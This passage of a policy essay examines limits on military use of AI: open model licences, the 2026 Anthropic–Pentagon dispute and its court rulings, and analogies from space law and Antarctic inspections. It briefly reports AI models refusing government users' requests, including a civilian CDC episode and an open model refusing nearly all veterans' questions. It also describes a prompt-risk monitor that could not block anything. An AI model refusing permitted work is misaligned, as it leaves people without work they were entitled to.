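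Several leading developers have released models under licences that don't ban military use. DeepSeek's first model licence banned military use "in any way", but the company released R1 in January 2025 under the standard MIT licence, which has no such limit. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models that August under the similarly permissive Apache licence. EdgeRunner built its military models on gpt-oss-20b and Mistral Small 3.2, which also has an Apache licence, so it needed no special permission for either.

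Bans on military use also do little to limit what others can learn from a closed model. In July 2026 the defence news site C4ISRNet reported that Chinese military researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train their own defence systems. They reportedly did so even though neither company publishes the weights of its leading models and both can monitor their customers.

For open-weight models such as gpt-oss-20b, which refused nearly all of the veterans' questions, refusal training may now restrict military use more than the licence does.

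## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Usage terms limit a military only if it accepts them. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its last two limits on military use of Claude, and Anthropic refused. The dispute is the best public test so far of whether a supplier can keep its own limits when its customer is a state. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the two sides agree on most of the facts in it.

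### The any-lawful-use clause

From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic offers governments, under looser terms than the public gets. By January 2026 these terms allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but they had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Lethal autonomous warfare here roughly means the use of fully autonomous weapons.

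Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what military users asked Claude to do. Claude Gov had a tool that scored how risky each prompt was, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the customer use a model for any legal purpose, even one the supplier's own policy prohibits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in all the department's contracts for AI services.

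The clause matters most where the law allows a use or does not address it. US policy regulates autonomous weapons but does not ban them, so using a model in a weapon that chooses its own targets could be lawful once officials had approved it. Surveillance law largely governs how an agency collects information, and may not stop the agency from having a model combine millions of lawfully collected records into profiles of individual people. Under the clause, the government is also the first to judge whether a use is lawful, and few outsiders could challenge that judgement when the model runs on a classified network.

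Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not these two.

### From the ultimatum to the courts

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the designation would imply that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while invoking the Act would imply that it was essential to it.

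Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*.

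Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws on 3 March, and the company received notice the next day. Also on 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about their draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

Because the two laws send disputes to different courts, Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued an injunction on 26 March that suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and one of the designations, but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused on 8 April to pause the other designation. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply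 during a war. The Pentagon reconsidered the designation in early June and kept it, as Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon's main argument is that it is undemocratic for a company to forbid military uses that the law allows. Voters elect the president who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts decide what those forces may do, but no voter gave the company's executives a say in military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military.

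The Pentagon also argued that commanders need to know in advance whether a tool will work. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it. Government lawyers added that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the military cannot evaluate them the way it evaluates hardware, so Anthropic could build its own moral judgements into a new version without the Pentagon noticing.

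Anthropic answered the practical argument fairly well. It submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The government did not rebut this evidence, and it conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The government's case therefore came to depend on whether it could trust Anthropic.

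The democratic argument is stronger, but it doesn't show that a company must supply whatever the government may lawfully use. A company that openly declines to sell a product for one purpose has no veto over that purpose if the government can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. The Pentagon would have a better case if only one company made a model good enough for a job the military had to do.

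Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It gave different reasons for its two refusals. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. He said this judgement came from knowing how the company's models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the military's expertise. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

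The reliability argument is more persuasive than the surveillance argument. A developer usually knows its model's weaknesses better than a customer does, and better models could eventually remove the objection. The surveillance argument is about what the law should be, and a company has no special authority on that. Anthropic can still reply that it was only deciding what to sell, and that Congress might update the law too late to prevent the harm.

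*The Non-Proliferation Trap*, a commentary from the Indian policy institute Takshashila, argues that Anthropic helped create its own problem. Anthropic and other frontier developers spent years comparing AI to nuclear weapons and calling for controls on its spread, while presenting themselves as its responsible stewards. The government could accept that AI is that dangerous and still reject the companies as stewards, since an elected government has a stronger claim than a company to control such a weapon. The commentary also suggests that the companies' warnings may have been partly an attempt to keep out competitors.

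This argument may explain some of the politics, but it doesn't fit the legal record well. Michael argued in his memo that the Pentagon could not rely on Anthropic, not that AI is too powerful to leave in private hands. The threat to use the Defense Production Act fits Takshashila's argument better, because it implied that Claude was too important for its maker to withhold. Even if AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, that is a reason for the state to control who has it, not to exempt itself from limits on using it.

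### What the courts decided

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had not first given it a fair chance to respond. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "ideology" in his announcement, and Michael's memo included the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons it had become a risk. Michael dated it 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

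She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. The law in her case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system, which a supplier does not do by openly stating its contract terms.

The ruling settles much less about who may limit military use. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Under her reasoning, the government may stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes but may not punish the company for publicly defending them.

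On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against Anthropic. The law in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a similar definition but uses the phrase "otherwise manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority read "manipulate" to mean merely to skilfully arrange, operate or control something, so a supplier's motive did not matter. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warns that the ruling treats ordinary, transparent licence terms as a security threat.

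Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made much the same objection in her dissent. She wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

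The two courts disagreed about motive, but each finding best explains a different part of what the government did. A dispute over terms is a plausible reason to remove Claude from military systems. Retaliation explains much better than such a dispute why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, and why a company that sells to the Pentagon could not do unrelated business with Anthropic.

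Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, came closest to the broader question when he wrote that the president and the secretary of war "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". But he was deciding which risks the Pentagon must accept in its own systems, and he did not hold that a company has to sell its model without limits. Neither court had to decide whether the government could force a company to sell on those terms, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act.

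The D.C. Circuit's treatment of model safeguards may be the most important part of its ruling for safety norms. The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority counted these restrictions, along with the dispute over contract terms, as evidence that Claude could be unreliable in military operations. In the California case, the government's example of such refusals was a 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency using the ordinary commercial model. If safety training can help justify excluding a supplier, companies that want military contracts have a reason to train government variants to refuse less.

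| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | Designation suspended, 26 March | Request to pause designation refused, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |
| Free-speech claim | Upheld | Rejected |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing, 13 October |

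Neither case is clearly over. Anthropic has petitioned the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, with no decision on the petition.

In California, the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. ABC News reported in late September that Lin's ruling remained in effect. The government's earlier appeal of the March injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including when contractors work on them, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's wider boycott.

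### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI says it kept limits in its February deal alongside the any-lawful-use clause. Those limits cover the same two subjects over which the Pentagon had just blacklisted Anthropic.

The Pentagon may have accepted OpenAI's limits because they mostly restate existing law, which would make them compatible with the clause but much weaker than Anthropic's. Or it may have objected more to Anthropic's public stand than to its limits. The published parts of OpenAI's contract do not show which explanation is right. In an internal message that leaked to the press, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater".

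Google and xAI presumably accepted the any-lawful-use clause in their May agreements for classified systems, because Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract. The documents The Intercept had obtained by September do not show whether either company kept any limits of its own.

### What the limits cost and what they achieved

Anthropic kept both limits and lost some business as a result. More than a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

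Those larger losses were only forecast, and the March injunction prevented many of them. The government pointed out in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen. In April the White House discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. A smaller supplier, without a model the government badly wanted, might well have given in.

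Anthropic's limits achieved less than its resistance might suggest. Even before the dispute, the company could not check whether the military followed these limits. Afterwards, the Pentagon could turn to competitors on terms it preferred. Anthropic's refusal may have kept Claude out of some uses, but it could not stop the Pentagon from using other companies' models for the same purposes.

The dispute could still discourage other suppliers from setting limits. Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members feared similar treatment, and the later D.C. Circuit ruling gives them more reason to worry. But some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed, in a personal capacity, a brief supporting Anthropic.

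So far, no supplier has clearly changed its policy for civilian customers because of the dispute. OpenAI had already dropped its general ban on military use in 2024, and the restrictions Anthropic offered to remove were in its military terms. Because Anthropic already had separate terms for the Pentagon, it could make concessions there without loosening the rules for everyone else.

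## How "peaceful purposes" came to be read in outer space

Anthropic and the Pentagon could go to court over their dispute. The UN's AI panel must stay within the "non-military domain", but no court is likely to rule on what that means. The closest precedent is in space law, where the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 reserves the Moon for "peaceful purposes" without defining the phrase. Governments have disagreed about its meaning ever since.

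### What Article IV covers

The first paragraph of Article IV bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, celestial bodies and anywhere else in space. Under the official text (United Nations, 2002), states may not "place in orbit", "install" or "station" them. It does not mention conventional weapons. It also does not prohibit a nuclear missile from passing through space on its way to a target, because the missile never enters orbit.

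The second paragraph covers only the Moon and other celestial bodies, which states must use "exclusively for peaceful purposes". It bans military bases, installations, fortifications, weapons tests and military manoeuvres there. It allows military personnel to do scientific research or other peaceful work, and allows any equipment needed for peaceful exploration. Buzz Aldrin, a serving Air Force officer, could therefore walk on the Moon without breaching the treaty.

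| | Orbit and open space | Moon and other celestial bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Banned | Banned |
| Tests of conventional weapons | Not banned by Article IV | Banned |
| Military bases and manoeuvres | Not banned by Article IV | Banned |
| "Exclusively for peaceful purposes" | Not required | Required |

No article defines "peaceful", and the treaty uses similar wording elsewhere without the word "exclusively". The preamble twice mentions using space "for peaceful purposes". Article IX requires states to consult before doing anything that could seriously interfere with other states' peaceful activities in space, and Article XI asks states to share information to promote cooperation in such activities.

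### Two readings

*Mitigating International Norms Through Contestation* (Persoz, 2023) explains that lawyers read "peaceful purposes" in two ways. The non-military reading rules out every military use, while the non-aggressive reading rules out only uses that violate the UN Charter, which prohibits the threat or use of force. A satellite that photographs missile silos for an army would be banned under the first reading but allowed under the second, because taking photographs is not a use of force.

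The non-military reading relies on the ordinary meaning of "peaceful" and on the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and expressly prohibits military measures there. The United States told other delegations that it wanted to base the Outer Space Treaty on the Antarctic Treaty.

The main legal argument for the non-aggressive reading is that Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves every state's right to defend itself. Gantt (2003), in *The Concept of "Peaceful Purposes"/"Peaceful Uses"*, argues that this right implies a right to prepare, by keeping armed forces and, within the limits of the Outer Space Treaty, by putting defensive equipment in orbit. But states can have a right to self-defence and still agree to keep their forces out of a particular place, as they did in Article IV of the treaty, which bans military bases on the Moon, including purely defensive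 ones.

### What the rules of interpretation favour

The usual method for settling such disputes comes from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Lawyers also apply its rules on interpretation to older treaties because those rules reflect customary law. Under Article 31, as reprinted in the legal commentary *Article 31 General rule of interpretation* (2017), the reader starts with the ordinary meaning of the words in their context, which includes the preamble, and in light of the treaty's purpose. Later practice also counts if it establishes that the parties agree on a meaning, and readers can use the drafting history to confirm a result or resolve an ambiguity.

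The ordinary meaning of "peaceful" favours the non-military reading, but not decisively. Few people would call an army's missile-tracking station "peaceful", and the word "exclusively" leaves little room for mixed purposes. But people sometimes call an army peaceful when it is not fighting anyone.

**Context** gives the non-military reading its strongest support. Article III already applies the UN Charter to all of space, so reserving the Moon for peaceful purposes would have added nothing if "peaceful" only meant "consistent with the Charter". Persoz points out that several delegations asked to extend the peaceful-purposes rule to all of space and the superpowers refused, which would make little sense if the rule only repeated the Charter.

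In *The “Peaceful Use” of Outer Space?*, Grunert (2021), a US Air Force lawyer, draws the opposite conclusion from Article III. Grunert thinks the article supports the non-aggressive reading because it makes international law, including the UN Charter, the standard for activities in space. This argument is convincing for orbit, but it doesn't explain why the drafters wrote a separate rule for the Moon.

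The rest of the second paragraph gives some support to both readings. A defender of the non-aggressive reading could argue that the ban on bases and manoeuvres would have been unnecessary if "peaceful" already excluded everything military. But the permission for soldiers to do scientific research would also have been unnecessary if "peaceful" already allowed any military activity short of aggression. The second point seems stronger, because drafters often add examples to a general ban but have less reason to write an exception to a ban that does not exist.

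The treaty's purpose does less to settle what "peaceful" means, because both sides can say they want peace and cooperation. Kilibarda uses purpose differently in *Space law revisited (1/3)*. Kilibarda accepts that the treaty contains no general ban on military activity in space, but notes that Article III requires states to act "in the interest of maintaining international peace and security". Putting weapons in space would very likely threaten both, so states should refrain from it whatever "peaceful" means. This is probably the best legal argument for limiting military activity in orbit. But it depends on predicting which systems are dangerous, and Kilibarda concedes that satellites that guide weapons can also make strikes more precise and spare civilians.

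Later practice is the best argument for reading "peaceful" as "non-aggressive", since more and more governments have adopted that reading. But much of the practice people cite consists of military satellites in orbit, where the treaty does not require exclusively peaceful use. A state can launch a spy satellite without taking any view on what "peaceful" means on the Moon, so governments' statements about the term are better evidence than their launches.

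Persoz would also give practice less weight when fear of a rival explains it, because a government acting out of fear may not be expressing its honest view of the law. But security concerns drive most military practice, so this approach would discount nearly all the evidence on one side. Persoz accepts that such practice should still carry some weight.

The drafting history favours the non-military reading. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union, France, Belgium and Egypt (then the United Arab Republic) treated "peaceful" as ruling out military use. Hungary asked for a definition because some American authorities took the word to mean "non-aggressive", a reading Hungary called "improper". India complained that others had "emphatically asserted" the same meaning. These objections show that the parties knew of the American reading before the treaty was signed but had not agreed on it.

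The non-military reading seems the better interpretation of the treaty as states adopted it. The non-aggressive reading has gained support mainly because of what happened afterwards.

### How the non-aggressive reading spread

The United States at first wanted the strict rule. On 10 October 1957, six days after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the American ambassador to the UN, Henry Cabot Lodge, proposed international inspections to ensure that states used space only for "peaceful and scientific purposes". He said the United States would join such a system without waiting for agreement on other disarmament questions. The Soviet Union also wanted to ban military uses, but only as part of a wider deal that covered American bases abroad.

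Persoz finds that both superpowers and their main allies used "peaceful" to mean "non-military" at this stage. By 1964, ten delegations had called for a binding rule covering the whole of space, including Egypt, which spoke for the entire Non-Aligned Movement.

Spy satellites changed American interests because they offered a way to count Soviet missiles, and a ban on military uses of space would have outlawed them. In December 1959 a draft policy by the National Aeronautics and Space Council (1959) proposed studying how to define "peaceful uses of outer space" in the way that best served the United States. The Pentagon's version of one passage had a footnote to "peaceful" that read, "This does not necessarily exclude military applications". The State Department, NASA and other civilian bodies proposed a version without the footnote.

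Grunert treats both the study and the footnote as part of Eisenhower's policy, but neither appears in the excerpts from the January 1960 version in the Marshall Institute's *Eisenhower Directive*. Those excerpts do include instructions to use reconnaissance satellites as soon as practicable and to look for ways to limit foreign objections to military spacecraft. They also include a suggestion to claim a right of transit for objects "not equipped to inflict injury or damage". This wording is close to the non-aggressive reading, though it doesn't use that term.

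The United States launched its first successful Corona spy satellite later in 1960. In December 1962, Senator Albert Gore Sr. told a UN committee that the United States took "peaceful" to mean "non-aggressive and beneficial". He wanted to judge each activity by whether it complied with the UN Charter and other international law, because he saw "no workable dividing-line between military and non-military uses".

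Gore had a point about the technology. In *U.S. Policy on Outer Space* (1959), the National Security Council had listed planned satellites for weather, communications and navigation, and expected most of them to serve both soldiers and civilians. But some satellites were plainly military, such as those built to photograph Soviet missile sites.

The United States repeated its definition in 1965 but did not put it on record while negotiating the treaty. Persoz thinks this discretion helped the new reading survive. American leaders kept publicly praising the peaceful use of space, so other governments had little occasion to argue openly about the term, which might have reaffirmed its older meaning.

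The Soviet Union at first publicly insisted that "peaceful purposes" meant non-military ones, despite its own military use of space, according to a passage Maogoto quotes in *The Military Ascent into Space*. In April 1963 it proposed a declaration under which collecting intelligence by satellite would be incompatible with mankind's objectives in space, according to the news report *Russia Proposes World Space Pact*. The declaration the UN adopted that December left this out. By 1972 the Soviet Union had signed an arms control agreement with the United States that protected the satellites each side used to check the other's compliance.

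By 2008, Russia and China, America's two main rivals in space, were working with a definition of "peaceful purposes" much like America's. That year they proposed a treaty against weapons in space, which has never been adopted. At meetings held to prepare the draft, attended by more than 50 states, participants took "peaceful purposes" to include non-aggressive military uses.

France changed its position more openly. In 1966 it welcomed the "prohibition of militarization" on celestial bodies. When it signed the Moon Agreement in January 1980, it declared that the agreement's article on peaceful purposes merely restated the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force. Nobody seems to have objected. Persoz warns against treating this silence as consent, since few governments cared much about the Moon Agreement and only 18 had ratified it by 2022.

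Japan kept a stricter reading for longer. When it set up its space agency in 1969, its parliament resolved to use space "for peaceful purposes only". Japan took this to mean "non-military", according to the think tank JIIA, and the government confirmed that meaning in 1985, ISDP's *The Evolution of Japan’s Space Strategy* reports. A law passed in May 2008 relaxed the interpretation to "non-aggressive" (Aoki, 2010). The Japan Times' *New space policy result of regional tensions* (2008) linked the change to China's growing military presence in space and North Korea's missile programme.

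Japan fits Persoz's explanation that the American reading spread through a security dilemma. Once one state adopts a permissive reading, its rivals have to plan for what that state might do. They can keep to the strict reading and accept a disadvantage, or adopt a looser one. Each state that loosens its reading gives others a reason to do the same.

### INTELSAT, Inmarsat and the space station

Negotiators faced the same question when they set up international satellite operators. Gantt argues that the founding agreements support the non-aggressive reading, but some of this evidence is stronger than the rest.

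The agreement for INTELSAT, a global communications operator, took effect in 1973 and did not use the phrase "peaceful purposes". It excluded "military purposes" only from certain specialised services. INTELSAT's ordinary public service carried both military and civilian messages, and the technology made it practically impossible to tell them apart. The agreement for EUTELSAT, the European operator, had a similar exclusion. Gantt infers that the drafters accepted non-aggressive military use. They may well have, but the agreements provide little evidence of what "peaceful" means because the word isn't in them. They do show that negotiators could explicitly exclude military uses when they wanted to.

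Inmarsat, which provided communications for ships, is a better example. Its founding convention required it to "act exclusively for peaceful purposes", the same standard that Article IV sets for the Moon. Gantt notes that navies used its satellites. If other members accepted that use, they were treating at least some military communications as peaceful.

The partners in the International Space Station could not agree on a definition of "peaceful purposes", so in 1988 they agreed to let each partner decide whether a use of its own modules was peaceful. This avoided a deadlock, but it meant that the same experiment could be acceptable in one module and forbidden in the next. The any-lawful-use clause in Pentagon contracts works similarly, since it makes the customer the first judge of what the rule allows.

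### What the phrase still forbids

The phrase "peaceful purposes" forbids very little in orbit. Grunert notes that a preamble can guide interpretation but cannot create a duty, and that states may put conventional weapons in orbit. Wiggins (*False start*, 2024) agrees that only celestial bodies must be used exclusively for peaceful purposes, and predicts that even offensive uses of space will eventually become accepted practice.

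Not everyone accepts that orbit is outside the rule. In one part of *Peaceful Purposes* (Cesari, Blount and Salmeri, for an International Institute of Space Law guide), Blount argues that customary law requires peaceful use throughout space, but concedes that states disagree about what this requires. If "peaceful" means only "non-aggressive", the rule adds almost nothing to the UN Charter.

On the Moon, the explicit bans on bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres apply under either reading. Salmeri goes further, claiming "universal agreement" that Article IV outlaws all military activity there, even for defence. That claim is too strong, given France's declaration. Persoz also finds that American space policies define "peaceful" broadly without distinguishing the Moon from orbit.

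The two readings would still give different results in some cases. Suppose an air force sent a rover to collect lunar ice and turn it into fuel for its satellites. The rover would not be testing a weapon or taking part in manoeuvres, and it is probably not a base. On the non-aggressive reading, the mission would be lawful. Salmeri thinks armed forces may do no more than support civilian mining, and that nobody may use lunar resources for military purposes. But Salmeri admits that the literal text gives less support to the second claim, because ice is no longer part of a celestial body once extracted.

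Scholars now seem to contest the non-aggressive reading more than governments do. The word "peaceful" does not appear in the chair's summary of the discussion of existing law at the 2022 UN talks on space threats. Governments argue more about what counts as force. The United States has called the term "use of force" unclear in space, and France announced in 2019 that it might use lasers against satellites that came too close to its own. Persoz objects that approaching a satellite is not in itself an armed attack. If states accept the French position, the non-aggressive reading will allow more than it used to.

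### Who would define the "non-military domain"

The history of "peaceful purposes" suggests that when nobody defines a term, the most capable states tend to define it through what they do. The United States wanted to keep its satellites, and its definition protected them. Other governments adopted that definition as they acquired satellites or began to worry about a rival's. For AI, the United States and China are best placed to define terms this way, because they have both the leading developers and large armed forces.

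Specific bans have lasted better than the general phrase "peaceful purposes". No state has built a military base on the Moon or tested a weapon there. This is only weak evidence that specific wording works, since few states can reach the Moon and none has had a pressing military reason to go. Still, a resolution that listed the activities its panel could study would leave less to argue about than one that named a "domain".

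"Non-military" is clearer than "peaceful", because nobody could plausibly read it as "non-aggressive". But a frontier model that serves both a bank and an air force is neither wholly civilian nor wholly military, which is the difficulty Gore raised about satellites. This is less of a problem for the EU AI Act, because EU courts can interpret its exclusion.

The biggest limit of the analogy is that "peaceful purposes" permits conduct, whereas a military exclusion puts conduct outside the rules. A government that calls its spy satellite peaceful still has to follow the rest of the Outer Space Treaty. It must pay for damage if the satellite falls on another country, and it must consult other states before causing harmful interference. If a government successfully claims that an AI system is military, none of the AI Act's rules apply to that system.

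Governments that want more freedom therefore gain from reading "peaceful" broadly in space law and "military" broadly in AI rules. The broad reading of "military" could do more damage, because it would remove every duty in the instrument instead of relaxing one limit.

Another difference is that Article IV limited what armies could do on the Moon, so a looser reading weakened an existing limit, while the UN's AI resolution never set out to limit armies. The risk with the resolution is that governments will use the exclusion to block civilian work, for example by objecting when the panel studies a model that armed forces have bought. The panel's September 2026 brief on losing control of AI agents is mildly encouraging, since it covered faults that military agents could share.

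Civilian bodies also start from a better position with AI than they did with satellites. Governments developed the first spy satellites in secret for their own use, whereas companies usually sell frontier models to the public before armies adopt them. Researchers can therefore test a model and publish their findings before anyone claims it belongs to the military domain.

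## How military limits have fared in Antarctica and Svalbard

The phrase "peaceful purposes" has kept a stricter meaning in Antarctica, under the 1959 treaty, than in space. One reason is that the Antarctic negotiators wrote down much of what they meant by it. Another may be that armed forces never had much use for the continent.

### What the Antarctic Treaty bans and allows

Article I of the Antarctic Treaty reserves everything south of 60° South for peaceful purposes. It bans "any measures of a military nature" and gives three examples: setting up military bases and fortifications, carrying out manoeuvres, and testing weapons of any type. Su (2010), in *The ‘Peaceful Purposes’ Principle in Antarctica*, notes that the words "inter alia" and "such as" arguably make these examples illustrative, so an activity isn't lawful just because the list leaves it out. The Outer Space Treaty bans specific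 military activities on the Moon but has no general ban on military measures. An air force that collected lunar ice to make satellite fuel might therefore be within the law, but a similar project in Antarctica would be much harder to defend.

Article I(2) of the Antarctic Treaty allows military personnel and equipment for scientific research "or for any other peaceful purpose". According to *Participación argentina en inspecciones antárticas* (Conde Garrido, 2023), Argentina's delegation proposed this provision. The other negotiators had practical reasons to accept it, since navies supplied the research stations and private funding could not have covered the cost. The Chilean and Argentine armed forces still ran several stations in 2010 (Su, 2010). The treaty does not limit what share of a station's staff may be soldiers.

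The Antarctic Treaty therefore lets armed forces work in Antarctica, but under the same rules and inspections as everyone else. The EU AI Act does roughly the opposite by exempting military uses altogether.

Article V bans all nuclear explosions in Antarctica and the disposal of radioactive waste there. It does not ban nuclear power, and the United States ran a reactor at its McMurdo station until 1972. Article V is easier to apply than Article I because a nuclear explosion is unlawful whatever its purpose, whereas the lawfulness of a radio mast under Article I can depend entirely on what its owner uses it for.

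### What inspectors have found

Article VII lets the 29 consultative parties, which do substantial research in Antarctica and take part in decisions, send observers to inspect any station at any time. The observers can examine all equipment, board ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading, and inspect sites from the air. The Soviet Union accepted this while resisting on-site inspection elsewhere. Press and McGee (2026), in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System*, say the precedent prepared the way for inspections under later treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention.

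States had carried out 60 inspections in Antarctica by February 2020, according to CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, whose author, William Muntean, led an American inspection that year. The Australian Antarctic Division lists another in December 2023, and the United States carried out one in January 2026, bringing the total to at least 62. Counts differ slightly, with the CSIS paper giving 17 American inspections by 2020 and Muntean's *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (2026) calling the latest one the 16th.

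No inspection is publicly known to have found a breach of the military ban. In 2020 the American team visited Chinese, Italian and South Korean stations and found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. It found military personnel at the Italian and South Korean stations, but the treaty allows this. Australian inspectors visited Chinese, Russian and other sites that season. They reported in the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* (2020) that all the sites complied, including with the rules on non-militarisation.

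In January 2026 American officials spent five days inspecting Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations. The treaty parties welcomed the resulting report when they met in Hiroshima that May, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026). The communiqué does not mention any findings.

This record is good evidence that nobody has built a missile base or weapons range at the sites inspectors visited, but weaker evidence about anything easier to hide. Inspections are expensive and depend on the weather, so inspectors rarely visit many sites and have never visited some, as Press and McGee point out. Most stations also get some warning. In 2020 the Americans gave about 36 hours' notice before reaching the first one. Conde Garrido adds that since the 1990s inspectors have paid more attention to waste, fuel and environmental permits than to soldiers.

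If inspectors did find a problem, only the inspected state could decide what to do about it. No administrative body oversees the treaty, according to NTI's *Antarctic Treaty*, and a dispute can go to the International Court of Justice only if every state in the dispute agrees.

Article VII also requires each state to give advance notice of its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel or equipment it plans to send. This requirement works badly. CSIS reports that by 2023 only 10 of the 29 consultative parties had filed an annual report in each of the previous ten years. China filed none for several years before resuming, and parties "almost never" reported on military personnel and equipment. Szpak (2025) is more positive in *Antarctic Security and Adequacy of Legal Regulations*, saying that most parties comply on military matters, though China often has not. Szpak gives examples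 of states that reported military involvement, including Brazil, India and Japan, so CSIS may overstate how rare such reports are.

### Satellite stations and navigation receivers

Most current complaints are about equipment that research stations have good reasons to own. An antenna that downloads sea ice measurements can also download pictures of warships. A receiver at a precisely known position helps correct navigation satellite signals, which both survey ships and missiles can use.

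The United States complains mainly about China. VOA (2024) reported that, according to the Pentagon, China's dual-use technology and research in Antarctica are probably meant, at least partly, to improve its armed forces, and Chinese stations there can serve as reference points for the BeiDou navigation system. According to a study described in Radio Canada International's *Satellite imagery reveals construction progress on new Chinese Antarctic base* (2023), a ground station planned for China's newest base, Qinling, might intercept signals from Australia and New Zealand and collect data on rockets launched there.

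Szpak draws on earlier research to report more specific allegations. Chinese military specialists reportedly helped build a radar at Zhongshan station in 2007–08, and a military logistics expert reportedly supported BeiDou work in 2013–14. China did not mention either in its reports under the treaty, although Chinese sources had publicly acknowledged the radar work. Russia also faces suspicions that its satellite-navigation facilities help track missiles.

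Alexander Gray, a former White House official, told China Decoded that the US administration believes China is militarising some bases and keeps undeclared soldiers there. He offered no evidence. China's embassy in Washington answered that its activities are "consistent with the stipulations of the Antarctic Treaty System", according to the Modern War Institute.

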